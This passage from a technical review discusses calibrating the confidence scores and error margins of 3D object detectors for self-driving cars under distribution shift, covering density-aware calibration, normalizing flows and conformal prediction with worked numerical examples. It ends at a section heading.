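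A tracker or planner could treat high uncertainty as a warning to slow down, but to weigh a detection against other evidence it needs a probability or an error in metres, not just a ranking. One option is to feed the uncertainty into a post-hoc correction. Beemelmanns and colleagues do this with feature density, which estimates how common an object's features were in training. Evidence is missing on whether dropout, ensembles and evidential learning give calibrated uncertainties under shift. Pitropov's group measured calibration on data without a shift, as did Beemelmanns's group for dropout and ensembles. Durasov's group tested under a shift but did not measure calibration.

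## Adjusting the correction to how familiar each detection is

The post-hoc corrections described so far adjust a box in heavy snow the same way as a box with the same score in sunshine. Density-aware calibration varies the correction with feature density, so a detection with unfamiliar features can get a lower score or a wider error margin.

Suppose 100 boxes in the calibration data have a score of 0.8. Eighty look like typical training objects and have a precision of 0.85, and 20 look unusual and have a precision of 0.6. Their overall precision is 0.8, so a correction based only on the score changes nothing. In snow, 70 of every 100 such boxes look unusual, and precision falls to 0.675. A correction that also used familiarity would score the two groups 0.85 and 0.6, so its average score in snow would also fall to 0.675, without needing labelled data from snow.

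The argument assumes that precision at each level of familiarity stays the same after a shift, and how well the method works depends largely on how closely this holds.

Research on image classifiers supports the starting point. *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance* (2025) analyses "proximity bias", in which predictions with the same confidence differ in accuracy depending on how many similar examples surround them. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that fixed corrections worked well under mild image corruption, but lost their effect as the corruption increased and made calibration worse in severe cases. Density can also be computed in a single pass of the network, which avoids the grouping problem that affected ensembles on nuScenes.

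### From noisy photographs to feature density

An earlier remedy changed the data used to fit the correction. Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, added random noise to held-out photographs before fitting, as a stand-in for shifts that nobody can predict. They used ten noise levels, chosen so that the classifier's accuracy fell in equal steps from normal to chance.

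One classifier of small photographs had an average calibration error of 0.158 under rotations, shears, shifts and zooms when its temperature scaling was fitted on clean images. Fitting it on noisy images instead lowered the error to 0.053. This usually helped, but it raised the error from 0.045 to 0.093 for one network trained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection.

It also made temperature scaling much worse on clean images, where the error was about as high as with no correction. If clean images need a temperature of 1.2 and very noisy ones need 3, for example, a single value in between suits neither. Isotonic regression largely avoided this problem, which Tomani and colleagues attribute to its greater flexibility.

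Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, gave each image its own temperature instead. Their method, DAC, compares the image's features at several layers of the network with those of training images. At layer l, the distance s_l to the k-th most similar training image measures how unfamiliar the image is. The temperature is a weighted sum of these distances:

$$S=w_0+\sum_{l=1}^{L}w_l\,s_l$$

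If DAC uses a single layer, with w₀ = 0.5 and w₁ = 3, an image at a distance of 0.3 gets a temperature of 1.4, and one at 0.8 gets 2.9. In a two-class problem, a logit of 2 then gives a confidence of 0.81 for the first image and 0.67 for the second. The weights w₁ to w_L must be positive, because a negative weight would make the classifier more confident about outliers. DAC learns the weights from ordinary held-out images, with no noise added. Another correction, such as temperature scaling, can follow it.

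DAC lowered the average calibration error of one temperature-scaled classifier on clean and corrupted ImageNet photographs from 6.6% to 4.8%. For another, it made almost no difference (8.81% against 8.79%). Most other combinations of classifier and correction also improved, though the error of one on a smaller dataset rose from 11.0% to 15.0%.

Tests on natural shifts gave weaker results. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tried DAC on eight tasks with changes such as a new hospital scanner or a new location. It helped substantially with mammograms from a different scanner, hurt some corrections on tissue slides with different staining, and had little effect on several other datasets. Adding unrelated photographs of textures to the calibration data, about a tenth as many as the ordinary images, improved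 calibration under shift more reliably but often worsened it on familiar data. The detector version of DAC was tested mainly on simulated corruptions, so its results may not carry over to real shifts.

Two related methods use density to compute the network's output. *Density-Softmax* (2023) multiplies a classifier's logits by the feature density before converting them to probabilities, so an unfamiliar input gets nearly equal probabilities for all classes. *Density-Regression* (2024) extends the idea to networks that predict quantities. In its hardest test, its calibration error was 20.7, compared with 27.3 for an ordinary network and 22.6 for an ensemble. Its error on familiar data was 0.08, so using density removed only a small part of the error that unfamiliar data added.

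### Measuring how familiar a query is

In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns and colleagues extended density-aware calibration to 3D detectors. An image classifier has one feature vector per image, but driving requires a separate estimate for each object. Transformer detectors make this easy because they already have a vector for each candidate object, called the object query, which has 256 numbers in this paper.

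The method first runs the finished detector on its training data and stores the final query vectors that match labelled objects. It sorts them by class and fits a normalizing flow to each class. A normalizing flow is an invertible network f that maps complicated data onto a simple normal distribution. The density of a query vector v in class c is then

$$\log p_c(v)=\log \mathcal{N}(f_c(v))+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial v}\right|$$

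The first term is the log-density of the mapped vector under the normal distribution, and the second accounts for how much the mapping stretches or squeezes the space around v. For example, suppose v is a single number instead of 256, normally distributed around 3 with a standard deviation of 2. The mapping is then f(v) = (v − 3)/2. A typical value of 3 has a log-density of −0.92 − 0.69 = −1.6, and an unusual value of 9 has a log-density of −6.1.

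The real flows have 32 layers. Each layer leaves half of the numbers unchanged, and a small network uses them to compute how to scale and shift the other half. Swapping the halves between layers lets every number change. This design keeps the mapping easy to invert and the determinant easy to compute.

The next step combines the class densities, weighting each by the class's share ω_c of the stored queries:

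$$\log p(v)=\log\sum_{c=1}^{K}\omega_c\,p_c(v)$$

It then rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest 0.1% of log-densities in the training data as limits:

$$n(v)=\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\log p(v)-Q_{0.001}}{Q_{0.999}-Q_{0.001}}\right)$$

If the limits for cars are −400 and −200, a car query with a log-density of −250 gets 0.75. Each class has its own limits, which keeps rare classes from looking unfamiliar merely because they are rare. The weighting lowers the log-densities of a class with 1% of the queries by 4.6, but the limits for that class fall by about the same amount.

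Clipping also discards information about how far a query is outside the training range. With the same limits, log-densities of −410 (slightly outside) and −4,000 (far outside) both become 0.

Finally, the method compares n(v) with its mean and standard deviation on the calibration data:

$$\delta(v)=\frac{n(v)-\mu_n}{\sigma_n}$$

A value of −2 means the query's density is two standard deviations below average. This step is necessary because the detector and the flows have learned from the training queries, which therefore tend to have higher densities than new queries from equally familiar scenes. Without this step, most new objects would look somewhat unfamiliar even in clear weather.

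### Changing the four corrections

The density-aware version of temperature scaling multiplies the ordinary temperature T by a factor that depends on δ:

$$T(v)=T\,\varphi(k\,\delta(v)),\qquad \varphi(x)=1+\gamma\tanh(x)$$

The sensitivity k sets how strongly the temperature changes with density. Because tanh stays between −1 and 1, the gain limit γ keeps the factor between 1 − γ and 1 + γ.

For example, a box with a logit of 2 gets a score of 0.79 under ordinary temperature scaling with a temperature of 1.5. If the query's density is two standard deviations below the mean, a gain limit of 0.2 and a sensitivity of −1 give a factor of 1 + 0.2 × tanh(2) = 1.19. This raises the temperature to 1.79 and lowers the score to 0.75. With an extremely low density, the score would still round to 0.75.

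Like ordinary temperature scaling, the adjustment moves scores towards 0.5 when the temperature rises. For a box with a logit of −2, the same low density raises the score from 0.21 to 0.25. If snow has made the detector overconfident at low scores too, the adjustment increases that overconfidence.

The Platt version avoids this restriction by adjusting the scale a and the shift b separately:

$$z'=a\,z\,\varphi(k_1\delta)+b\,\varphi(k_2\delta)$$

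Beemelmanns and colleagues print this formula without the parameter a, but they count four parameters, so the omission is probably a misprint. With a = 1, b = −1 and a gain limit of 0.2, a logit of 2 ordinarily gives a score of 0.73, and density can lower that score only as far as 0.60. If b is 0, density cannot change the shift.

Isotonic regression has no temperature or shift to adjust, so the method combines the score s and the density deviation into a new input:

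$$u=w_s\,s+w_d\,\delta+b$$

It then fits a non-decreasing curve from u to the share of correct boxes. Only the order of the inputs affects this curve, so b has no effect and the two weights matter only through their ratio. If w_d is 0.05 times w_s, a box with a score of 0.80 and a density two standard deviations below average gets the same corrected score as a box with a score of 0.70 and average density. This version has no gain limit, but clipping still restricts δ. If n averages 0.6 on the calibration data with a standard deviation of 0.15, δ cannot fall below −4.

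For error margins, the method first scales and shifts each predicted variance, then multiplies it by a density factor:

$$\sigma'^2=(s\,\sigma^2+b)\,\varphi(k\,\delta)$$

Here s and b are constants fitted for each box parameter. Ordinary variance scaling has one constant per parameter, whereas this version has three. The benchmark doesn't include a version with the shift b but without density, so part of any improvement over ordinary scaling may come from the shift.

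Adjusting a detector's scores by density can change which of two boxes ranks higher, and therefore average precision, because two boxes with the same logit can get different temperatures. DAC does not change a classifier's answers, because it divides all the logits for one image by the same number. In practice, the detectors' mean average precision hardly changed, going from 38.3 to 38.4 for the camera detector and from 54.5 to 54.4 for the LiDAR detector.

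### The gain limit

The limit keeps one strange query from causing a drastic change. If a flow wrongly assigns a very low density to an ordinary car, the temperature is at most 20% too high, and in the example above the car's score drops by only 0.04.

It also prevents the method from correcting large errors. A score of 0.79 means 3.8 correct boxes for every false one, and the lowest score the density correction can produce in the example means 3.0. If heavy snow halves the ratio to 1.9, the score should be 0.65. The variance corrections are similarly restricted by gain limits of 0.3 for the camera detector and 0.15 for the LiDAR detector, so low density can widen their standard deviations by at most 14% and 7%. If a shift doubles the errors, the standard deviations need to double too.

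Beemelmanns and colleagues tested several gain limits. The table gives D-ECE in percent for class-wise corrections, first on clean data and then averaged over simulated corruptions.

| Correction | Without density | Limit 0.1 | Limit 0.2 | Limit 0.3 | Limit 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PETR, temperature | 5.3 → 10.3 | 5.9 → 9.9 | 5.8 → 9.7 | 5.7 → 9.7 | 5.7 → 9.7 |
| PETR, Platt | 4.0 → 8.0 | 4.2 → 8.0 | 3.9 → 7.8 | 4.0 → 7.8 | 4.1 → 7.8 |
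| SECOND, temperature | 7.8 → 13.4 | 7.8 → 13.5 | 7.4 → 13.0 | 7.2 → 12.9 | 7.0 → 12.7 |
| SECOND, Platt | 2.3 → 7.0 | 2.5 → 7.2 | 2.2 → 6.8 | 2.3 → 6.7 | 2.6 → 6.8 |

The choice of limit made little difference, and neither did density itself. Raising the limit did not bring the large improvement expected if the limit were the main obstacle, so the problem is more likely the density signal or the sensitivity fitted to it. The limit mattered more for the LiDAR detector's error margins. Under corruption, the MCA for the centre was 4.6% with a limit of 0.05 and 4.0% with a limit of 0.15, compared with 5.3% for ordinary scaling.

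The test data may have influenced the researchers' choice of limits. They write that they tuned the limits on familiar data and then kept them fixed for the shifted tests, but also that the chosen values give the best trade-off between familiar and shifted results, which implies that they had looked at both. The familiar-data figures for the chosen limits are also identical to the published test results.

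The effect on the results is probably small. Across the scores and centre margins of both detectors, four of the six chosen limits were best on familiar data and only one was best under corruption. Choosing the limits purely for the corrupted data would have lowered D-ECE by less than 0.3 points in every case.

### Results on familiar data and computing cost

Density made little difference to most class-wise corrections on clean nuScenes data. With isotonic regression, D-ECE stayed at 3.0% for the camera detector and fell from 1.9% to 1.8% for the LiDAR detector. The MCA for the centre fell from 1.7% to 1.5% for the camera detector and stayed at 1.5% for the LiDAR detector.

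Adding density to the temperature correction made it worse for the camera detector at every gain limit tested. Setting k to 0 would have given ordinary temperature scaling, but the fit minimises the negative log-likelihood, which can improve while D-ECE gets worse.

The largest gain on clean data came from adding density to the LiDAR detector's global isotonic regression, which applies the same correction to all classes. This lowered D-ECE from 9.9% to 5.2%. Density may help here by lowering the scores of classes that have many false boxes. A class-wise correction does this directly and reached 1.9% without density.

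The flows are also slow given how little they improve calibration. Beemelmanns and colleagues compared them with a Gaussian mixture, which describes the stored queries as a sum of bell-shaped clusters. Under simulated corruption, the flows gave a D-ECE 0.2 points lower than the mixture for both detectors, and an MCA for the centre less than 0.1 points lower. Their biggest advantage was on the LiDAR detector's heading, with an MCA of 8.1% against the mixture's 8.6%.

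The mixture looks like a better choice than the flows for a car because it is faster. On a data-centre graphics card, the flows took 9.0 milliseconds for a batch of 300, and the mixture took 0.6 milliseconds. A LiDAR that records 20 scans per second leaves 50 milliseconds for each, so the flows would use almost a fifth of that time and the mixture about 1%. The detectors have 900 queries, so both could take longer unless the software first discards candidates with low scores.

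### A sensitivity fitted in clear weather

The method fits the sensitivity k only to familiar data. It estimates how correctness varies with density in clean scenes, then applies the same relation in snow.

The flows learn only from queries that match real objects, so false boxes probably have lower densities even in clear weather. The fitted sensitivity may therefore mainly reflect the difference between objects and background. This difference is useful for correcting scores, but it gives little reason to expect the right adjustment for a real pedestrian in a blizzard.

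Suppose the fit gives k = −0.3, with a gain limit of 0.2. The temperature then rises by 6% for a box whose density is one standard deviation below average, and by 17% for a box four standard deviations below. Clean calibration data contain few boxes that far from the average, so the 17% figure depends more on the shape of the tanh curve than on observed errors.

The sensitivity could even have the wrong sign. DAC's positive weights prevent this, but the formulas in *Query2Uncertainty* contain no such constraint. If detections of unusual buses in the calibration data happen to be correct more often than their scores imply, the fitted correction could raise the detector's confidence in unfamiliar buses, and it would then do the same in snow. The risk is greatest for rare classes, where a few boxes can determine the fit.

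If the fitting data included some artificial shifts, as in the 2020 work by Tomani's group, the sensitivity would be estimated partly from lower densities. Beemelmanns's group did not test this combination.

### Limits of feature density

There is good evidence that feature density responds to some shifts. *OCCUQ* (2025) applied it to networks that predict which parts of the space around a car are occupied. Density fell as simulated corruption became more severe, and it almost completely separated the heaviest snow from clean data. In Beemelmanns's example, query densities fell steadily as camera images became brighter.

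A network can also give unfamiliar inputs features that resemble those of familiar ones. It learns to keep information that helps with its training task and may discard the rest, a problem known as feature collapse. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect photographs of dogs as unfamiliar using distances between its features. The AUC was 0.54, barely better than guessing, because the network had not learned the differences between dogs and cats. A detector might give a roadside statue the features of a pedestrian in the same way.

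Even when the features differ, most of their dimensions may be irrelevant to the shift. Li and colleagues improved the AUC by more than 10 points on average by keeping only the most useful directions in feature space. But they needed examples of the unfamiliar images to find those directions, and the best directions for one kind of image worked poorly for others. Engineers who fit a density model in clear weather cannot know which of a query's 256 dimensions will matter in snow.

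In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) describe two ways to reduce feature collapse. One constrains the network so that different inputs keep different features, and the other trains it to preserve more information, for example by reconstructing its input. They found that single-pass methods of this kind detected unfamiliar data well, but their uncertainties still followed accuracy poorly as a shift gradually increased.

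Density may not reveal the harmful shift caused by a misaligned LiDAR, because the query of a displaced car probably stays familiar. In the benchmark's misalignment test, density-aware variance scaling had a higher MCA for the centre than ordinary scaling (8.9% against 7.6%).

Density can also be low for familiar objects. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs* (2025) reports high uncertainty for some fences, poles and cyclists, all of which were in the training data. These are false alarms for a system that looks for unknown objects, but they can help calibration, because the network had misclassified many of these objects and lower confidence was appropriate. The correction does harm when it lowers the score of an unusual object that the detector recognises correctly, such as a brightly painted bus.

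The best place in the network to measure density is also uncertain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (2022) inserted unfamiliar objects into LiDAR scans and compared several ways of detecting them. Normalizing flows worked best on features from the detector's backbone, the part that processes the whole scan before the detector predicts any boxes, though the detector's ordinary class score did about as well. DAC likewise gave most weight to a few hidden layers and never to the final logits. *Query2Uncertainty* uses only the last decoder layer, so adding earlier layers might help.

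Similar methods have also left large errors on real shifts. *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (2023) tested ten methods on 12 image datasets. The methods based on feature density did much better than common alternatives but were still overconfident in many cases.

Unlike ordinary temperature scaling, density-aware calibration does not work on a closed detector, because it needs the query vectors and the training data. The original SECOND and PIXOR have no queries, so engineers would have to choose another feature vector for each box, perhaps from the position in the feature map where the detector predicted it. Retraining the detector changes its features, so engineers would also have to refit the density model and the corrections each time.

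## Conformal prediction for detected boxes

Conformal prediction turns a detector's output into an interval that contains the true value with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%. None of the corrections described so far offers this guarantee. The guarantee holds for a finite calibration set and requires no assumptions about the detector or the distribution of its errors, so engineers can apply the method to a closed detector from a supplier, however poorly that detector estimates its own uncertainty.

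A conformal guarantee can hold despite a software fault, but the boxes may have to be much larger. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, reported conformal margins for YOLOv8x, a 2D camera detector. In one configuration, the boxes had to grow by an average factor of 4.5. When Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, reran the same code one image at a time, a factor of 1.2 was enough. The code had probably misplaced the boxes when it processed several images at once. The published margins still kept the error at 4.9%, within their 5% budget.

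### A margin from ranked errors

Split conformal prediction uses labelled data that the detector did not train on. Suppose engineers have 999 matched detections and want a 90% interval for each car's forward position. They compute the size of each position error, sort the errors and take the 900th smallest as the margin. If it is 0.49 metres, every new box gets an interval of ±0.49 metres. In general, for n calibration errors and an error rate α, the margin is the error with rank

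$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

This works because, if the new box comes from the same source as the other 999, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 among all the errors. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 900 smallest, whatever the distribution of the errors. With fewer than nine calibration errors, k is larger than n, and no finite margin can guarantee 90% coverage.

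This version gives every box the same margin. A scaled version divides each error by the standard deviation the detector predicted for that box. If the 900th smallest ratio is 1.8, a box with a predicted deviation of 0.2 metres gets a margin of ±0.36 metres, and one with 0.5 metres gets ±0.90 metres. The variance head determines which boxes get wider margins, and the conformal step scales all the margins by the same factor.

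Su, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Collaborative Multi-Object Tracking with Conformal Uncertainty Propagation*, applied the scaled version to a LiDAR detector. They multiplied each predicted standard deviation by the conformal ratio and passed the result to a Kalman filter as the measurement's standard deviation. For normally distributed errors, the result is a correct standard deviation only at an error rate of about 32%. At 10%, the ratio for a perfectly calibrated detector is 1.64, so the filter would use standard deviations 64% too large.

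### Seven parameters and several classes

A 3D box has seven parameters. If each has a 90% interval, as many as 70% of boxes could have at least one true value outside its interval. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 10% error rate by seven, which gives each parameter an error rate of 1.43%. Each margin is then the 986th smallest of the 999 errors instead of the 900th. For normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, the margin grows from 0.49 to 0.74 metres.

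The heading interval can be useless after this correction. Suppose the detector mistakes the front for the back in 20 of the 999 calibration boxes. The 986th smallest heading error is then about 180 degrees, so the interval includes every possible heading.

Dividing the error rate equally makes the prediction regions larger than necessary when several parameters tend to be wrong in the same box. *Copula-based conformal prediction for object detection* (Mukama, Messoudi and colleagues, 2024) estimated how the errors in the four coordinates of a 2D box depend on each other and set the error rates accordingly. On BDD100K, its best version's 90% regions had 45% less volume (the product of the four interval widths) than those of the Bonferroni correction, so each interval was about 14% narrower on average. The method would improve very little on Bonferroni for a 3D detector if the errors in its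 seven box parameters were independent.

A coverage guarantee over all classes together can hide failures in one of them, as a global correction can. Class-conditional conformal prediction ranks the errors of each class separately, which guarantees 90% coverage for each. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) cites a recommendation of about 1,000 calibration samples per class, which is more than many datasets have for rare classes.

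However, the car does not know an object's true class. *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (2024) deals with this by predicting a set of classes that probably includes the true one, then using the largest margin for any class in the set. If the set contains pedestrian and cyclist, with margins of 0.3 and 0.5 metres, the box gets 0.5 metres. If the class sets are wrong at most 1% of the time and the box intervals at most 10%, both are right at least 89% of the time.

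### What the guarantee covers

The 90% guarantee is an average over objects, so coverage could be 95% for nearby cars and 60% for distant ones. It is also an average over possible calibration sets. The true coverage from a single set usually lies between 88% and 92% if the set has 999 independent errors, and between about 83% and 95% if it has 99.

The calibration boxes and the new box must also be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Driving data easily violate this condition. A LiDAR may record the same parked car in dozens of successive scans, with nearly the same error each time, so 999 boxes from 30 cars are much weaker evidence than 999 boxes from different cars. Treating each drive as one unit would account for this dependence, but would require labels from many drives.

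Most versions cover only detections matched to real objects. *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (2023) reports that adding a margin raised the share of signals lying entirely inside their boxes from 10.6% to 92.1%, but this excludes signals the detector missed. If a car's detector finds 700 of 1,000 pedestrians and 90% of those lie within their intervals, the intervals cover only 63% of all pedestrians. The intervals also don't indicate whether a reported pedestrian exists.

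### Bounding missed objects

Conformal risk control extends the guarantee to other kinds of error, including missed objects. It needs a loss that has an upper limit and never increases as the detector's output becomes more cautious. Taylor and colleagues use the share of objects in an image that have no matching box with a score of at least τ. For n calibration images with an average loss of R(τ), they choose the highest threshold that satisfies

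$$\frac{n}{n+1}R(\tau)+\frac{1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

The term 1/(n + 1) allows for the worst case, in which the detector misses every object in the new image. With 99 calibration images and a 20% limit on missed objects, the detector may miss at most 19.2% of objects in the calibration data at the chosen threshold. The expected share of missed objects in a new image from the same source is then at most 20%.

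Sometimes no threshold can meet the budget for missed objects. Lowering the threshold recovers only objects for which the detector proposed a box, and Taylor and colleagues found that 11% to 18% of objects had no matching box even at a threshold of 0.001. That detector therefore cannot meet a 10% budget. The calibration set can also be too small for any threshold to meet the budget. With n = 4 images, the term 1/(n + 1) alone uses up a 20% budget.

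Andéol and colleagues combine several guarantees by first choosing a score threshold that keeps enough boxes, then calibrating the box margins and class sets. They pair every labelled object with its nearest reported box, even if that box belongs to another object. A missed object therefore counts as an error unless the margin is large enough for the paired box to cover it.

In a test on COCO with the DETR detector and an error budget of 5% for box placement, the boxes had to grow by an average factor of only 1.06 when the loss was the uncovered share of each object's area, and 1.58 when it was the share of objects not entirely inside their boxes. The method places no limit on false alarms, and it kept about 19 boxes per image, more than twice the average number of objects.

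### Why a shift voids the guarantee

After a shift, the new error is more likely to have some ranks than others. If fog doubles the errors in the earlier example, the margin stays at 0.49 metres but coverage falls from 90% to 59%.

For losses between 0 and 1, the guaranteed limit on the error rate rises by at most the total variation distance between the old and new data. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. At a distance of 0.3, a guaranteed limit of 10% rises to 40%. Scans from a blizzard and from a sunny day hardly overlap, so their distance is close to 1 and the guarantee no longer usefully limits the error rate.

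A difference between the training data and the calibration data does not invalidate the guarantee. If engineers train a detector on data from Boston and calibrate it with labelled boxes from Singapore, the guarantee holds in Singapore, though the boxes may need wider margins.

### Weighting by likelihood ratios

Weighted conformal prediction gives more influence to calibration errors from conditions that are more common after the shift. The weight w(x) is the likelihood ratio, which compares how common an input x is in the new data and in the calibration data. *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) gives the share of calibration error i, when the new input is x, as

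$$p_i=\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}w(x_j)+w(x)}$$

Suppose 800 of the 999 calibration boxes are near and 199 are far, but half the boxes on a motorway are far. Each near box gets a weight of 0.625 and each far box 2.5. If the errors have standard deviations of 0.2 metres for near boxes and 0.4 metres for far ones, the unweighted margin is 0.40 metres and covers only 82% of boxes on the motorway. The weighted margin is 0.52 metres, which restores coverage to 90%.

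The new box's own share of the total weight counts as an infinite error. If that share exceeds 10%, no finite margin can guarantee 90% coverage. This happens when the calibration data contain almost no boxes like the new one. The infinite margin correctly reflects the lack of evidence, but a planner cannot use it.

Weighting also makes the calibration set less informative, as *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) points out. By a common rule of thumb, the 999 boxes in the motorway example are about as informative as 640 unweighted ones. Some worst-case bounds depend on the largest ratio and can reduce the effective number much further. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example where the ratio is about 21 for one small group and 0.99 for everything else. In that case, these bounds divide the size of the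 calibration set by 21, so 999 boxes would count as about 48.

Weighting needs the likelihood ratio, which a moving car may lack. Engineers can estimate the ratio from unlabelled recordings of the new conditions. A fleet could collect these over months, but a car that has just entered fog has only a few seconds of them. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) offers another correction, but it also depends on unlabelled data from the new conditions.

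The second requirement, stated in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), is that the relation between input and true value stays the same. If the weights depend only on distance and fog increases the errors at every distance, weighting leaves the margins too narrow. A misaligned LiDAR breaks the relation directly, because the same scan corresponds to a different true position.

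A related approach treats new conditions as an unknown mix of familiar ones. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested it on classification with 26 domains in varying proportions. Standard conformal prediction missed its coverage target for some mixes, while the adaptive versions met it for all. This approach could help when a car drives at night more often than its calibration data reflect, but not when it encounters a kind of weather missing from those data.

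### Updating the error rate from feedback

Online methods need no estimate of the shift. After each prediction, adaptive conformal inference checks whether the interval contained the true value and changes the working error rate:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-e_t)$$

Here e_t is 1 if the interval missed and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With a target α of 0.1 and γ of 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.009, which widens the next interval. A hit raises the rate by 0.001.

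The long-run share of misses approaches 10% for any sequence of data, even if the data are not exchangeable. Convergence can be slow, though. With these settings and a starting rate of 0.1, the share is guaranteed to be within 0.9 percentage points of the target after 10,000 predictions, but only within 9 points after 1,000. The long-run average can also meet the target when there are too many misses in a snowstorm and too few in the sunshine that follows.

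The size of the calibration errors also limits the method. If fog doubles normally distributed errors, the working rate has to fall from 0.1 to about 0.001, where the margin equals the largest of the 999 calibration errors. If the errors triple, even that margin is too narrow, and the method has to make some intervals infinite to maintain its guaranteed coverage.

The main obstacle is that a car does not receive the true box after each prediction. It could compare an early detection with a later one from closer range, but both may share an error caused by, for example, a misaligned sensor. The car also gets no feedback on objects that the detector never finds.

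### Experiments on driving data

The clearest results in bad weather come from Taylor and colleagues, who used conformal risk control to choose score thresholds for YOLOv8x and aimed to miss at most 20% of objects. On DAWN, a set of real traffic photographs in fog, rain, snow and sand, a single threshold for all weather missed 25.1% of objects in fog. Its miss rate in fog exceeded 20% in 98% of 200 random splits into calibration and test data. Using a separate threshold for each kind of weather kept the miss rate between 18.8% and 19.4%, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

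Darkness was much harder to handle. On BDD100K, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Thresholds calibrated on night images met the budget again, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, probably too many for a car to act on. The method also requires information about the current conditions, and the weather estimators that the researchers tried could not reliably identify fog from camera images.

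They therefore propose letting the user set how many false alarms, λ, are worth accepting to avoid one miss. The car keeps a box if its calibrated probability of being real is at least 1/(1 + λ), which is 9.1% for λ = 10. This rule has no conformal guarantee yet, and it depends on the probabilities being well calibrated. In DAWN's fog, 17% of boxes with probabilities near the 9.1% cut-off were real, so the rule would discard some boxes worth keeping.

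In *Conformal Prediction Meets Test-Time Uncertainty in Vision Foundation Models* (2025), Liu and Mohanty tested Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from text descriptions, on KITTI. Coverage fell short of its targets even in normal weather. For targets of 80%, 90% and 95%, it was 60%, 67% and 70% in normal weather and 58%, 65% and 69% in bad weather. Each figure is about three-quarters of its target, which would be expected if the thresholds were valid for the objects the detector found but the detector missed about a quarter of all objects.

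Ries and colleagues tested margins for 2D boxes from a detector with a variance head on KITTI, BDD100K and CODA, a collection of unusual road scenes. They set the error rate at 10% for each of the four coordinates, which guarantees only 60% coverage for the whole box. The table compares fixed margins with margins scaled by the predicted deviation. It reports the overlap between the label and the enlarged box, so a higher value means a tighter fit.

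| Dataset | Coverage, fixed | Coverage, scaled | Overlap, fixed | Overlap, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 75% | 72% | 75.0% | 80.4% |
| BDD100K | 74% | 72% | 43.2% | 46.2% |
| CODA | 72% | 70% | 44.8% | 50.6% |

Coverage exceeded 60% because the Bonferroni correction allows for the worst case, in which no two coordinates are wrong in the same box. Scaling made the boxes fit better on all three datasets but reduced coverage by two to three percentage points. This supports combining a variance head with a conformal step.

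The CODA result is weaker evidence about distribution shift than it seems. The detector was trained on BDD100K, but the researchers appear to have calibrated the margins on one part of CODA and tested them on the rest, in which case the guarantee should hold. The test does not show how well margins calibrated on ordinary roads work in unusual scenes.

They also tested class sets and box margins together, but only on KITTI, because they expected the class sets to be too large on the other two datasets. With a 5% error rate per coordinate, 88% of boxes lay inside their margins. The overlap was 59.0% with fixed margins and 70.2% with scaled ones.

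All of these coverage results are for 2D boxes. In 3D detection, conformal methods have mainly been used to combine sensors. *Cocoon* (2024) uses conformal uncertainty to weight camera and LiDAR features, and *Mutual Information-calibrated Conformal Feature Fusion for Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal 3D Object Detection* (2023) also uses it when fusing the two sensors, for cars in KITTI. Neither method is designed to produce 3D boxes with guaranteed coverage.

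No one appears to have published a test of how often conformal 3D boxes contain the true values after a distribution shift. The nuScenes benchmark of Beemelmanns and colleagues already has the data for one. The test would need to count missed objects as well as matched ones, and to report interval widths, because wide enough intervals can reach any coverage target.

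## Whether corrections fitted before a shift still work after it

Researchers disagree about whether a correction fitted on labelled data from one setting still works when the car drives in others. Beemelmanns and colleagues write that a correction tuned on familiar data will "collapse" on unfamiliar data, which is their main reason for adding feature density. Feng and colleagues concluded that their corrections carried over well from KITTI to nuScenes. Kuzucu and colleagues argue that a correction needs to be fitted on data from the setting where the detector will be used, because fitting it on another dataset can be worse than having no correction.

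Part of the disagreement over whether corrections still work is about what to compare. After a shift, a corrected detector can be much worse calibrated than it was before the shift, but still much better calibrated than the same detector without the correction. How well a correction works also depends on the type of shift.

### Errors that add up and errors that cancel

Suppose boxes with a score of 0.9 have a precision of 0.8 in clear weather, so the correction lowers their score to 0.8. In snow their precision falls to 0.7, which makes the corrected score 0.1 too high, but the original score would be 0.2 too high. The correction still reduces the error by 0.1, as it did in clear weather.

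If the detector is instead underconfident in clear weather, the same snow can make the correction harmful. Boxes scored 0.7 have a precision of 0.8 in clear weather, so the correction raises their score to 0.8. When snow lowers their precision to 0.7, the corrected score is 0.1 too high, while the original score would have been right.

A fixed correction still helps after a shift if the shift increases the error in the same direction. Most shifts a car encounters lower precision and increase box errors, so corrections that lower scores or widen margins should work better after them than those that raise scores or narrow margins.

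### Simulated corruption of nuScenes

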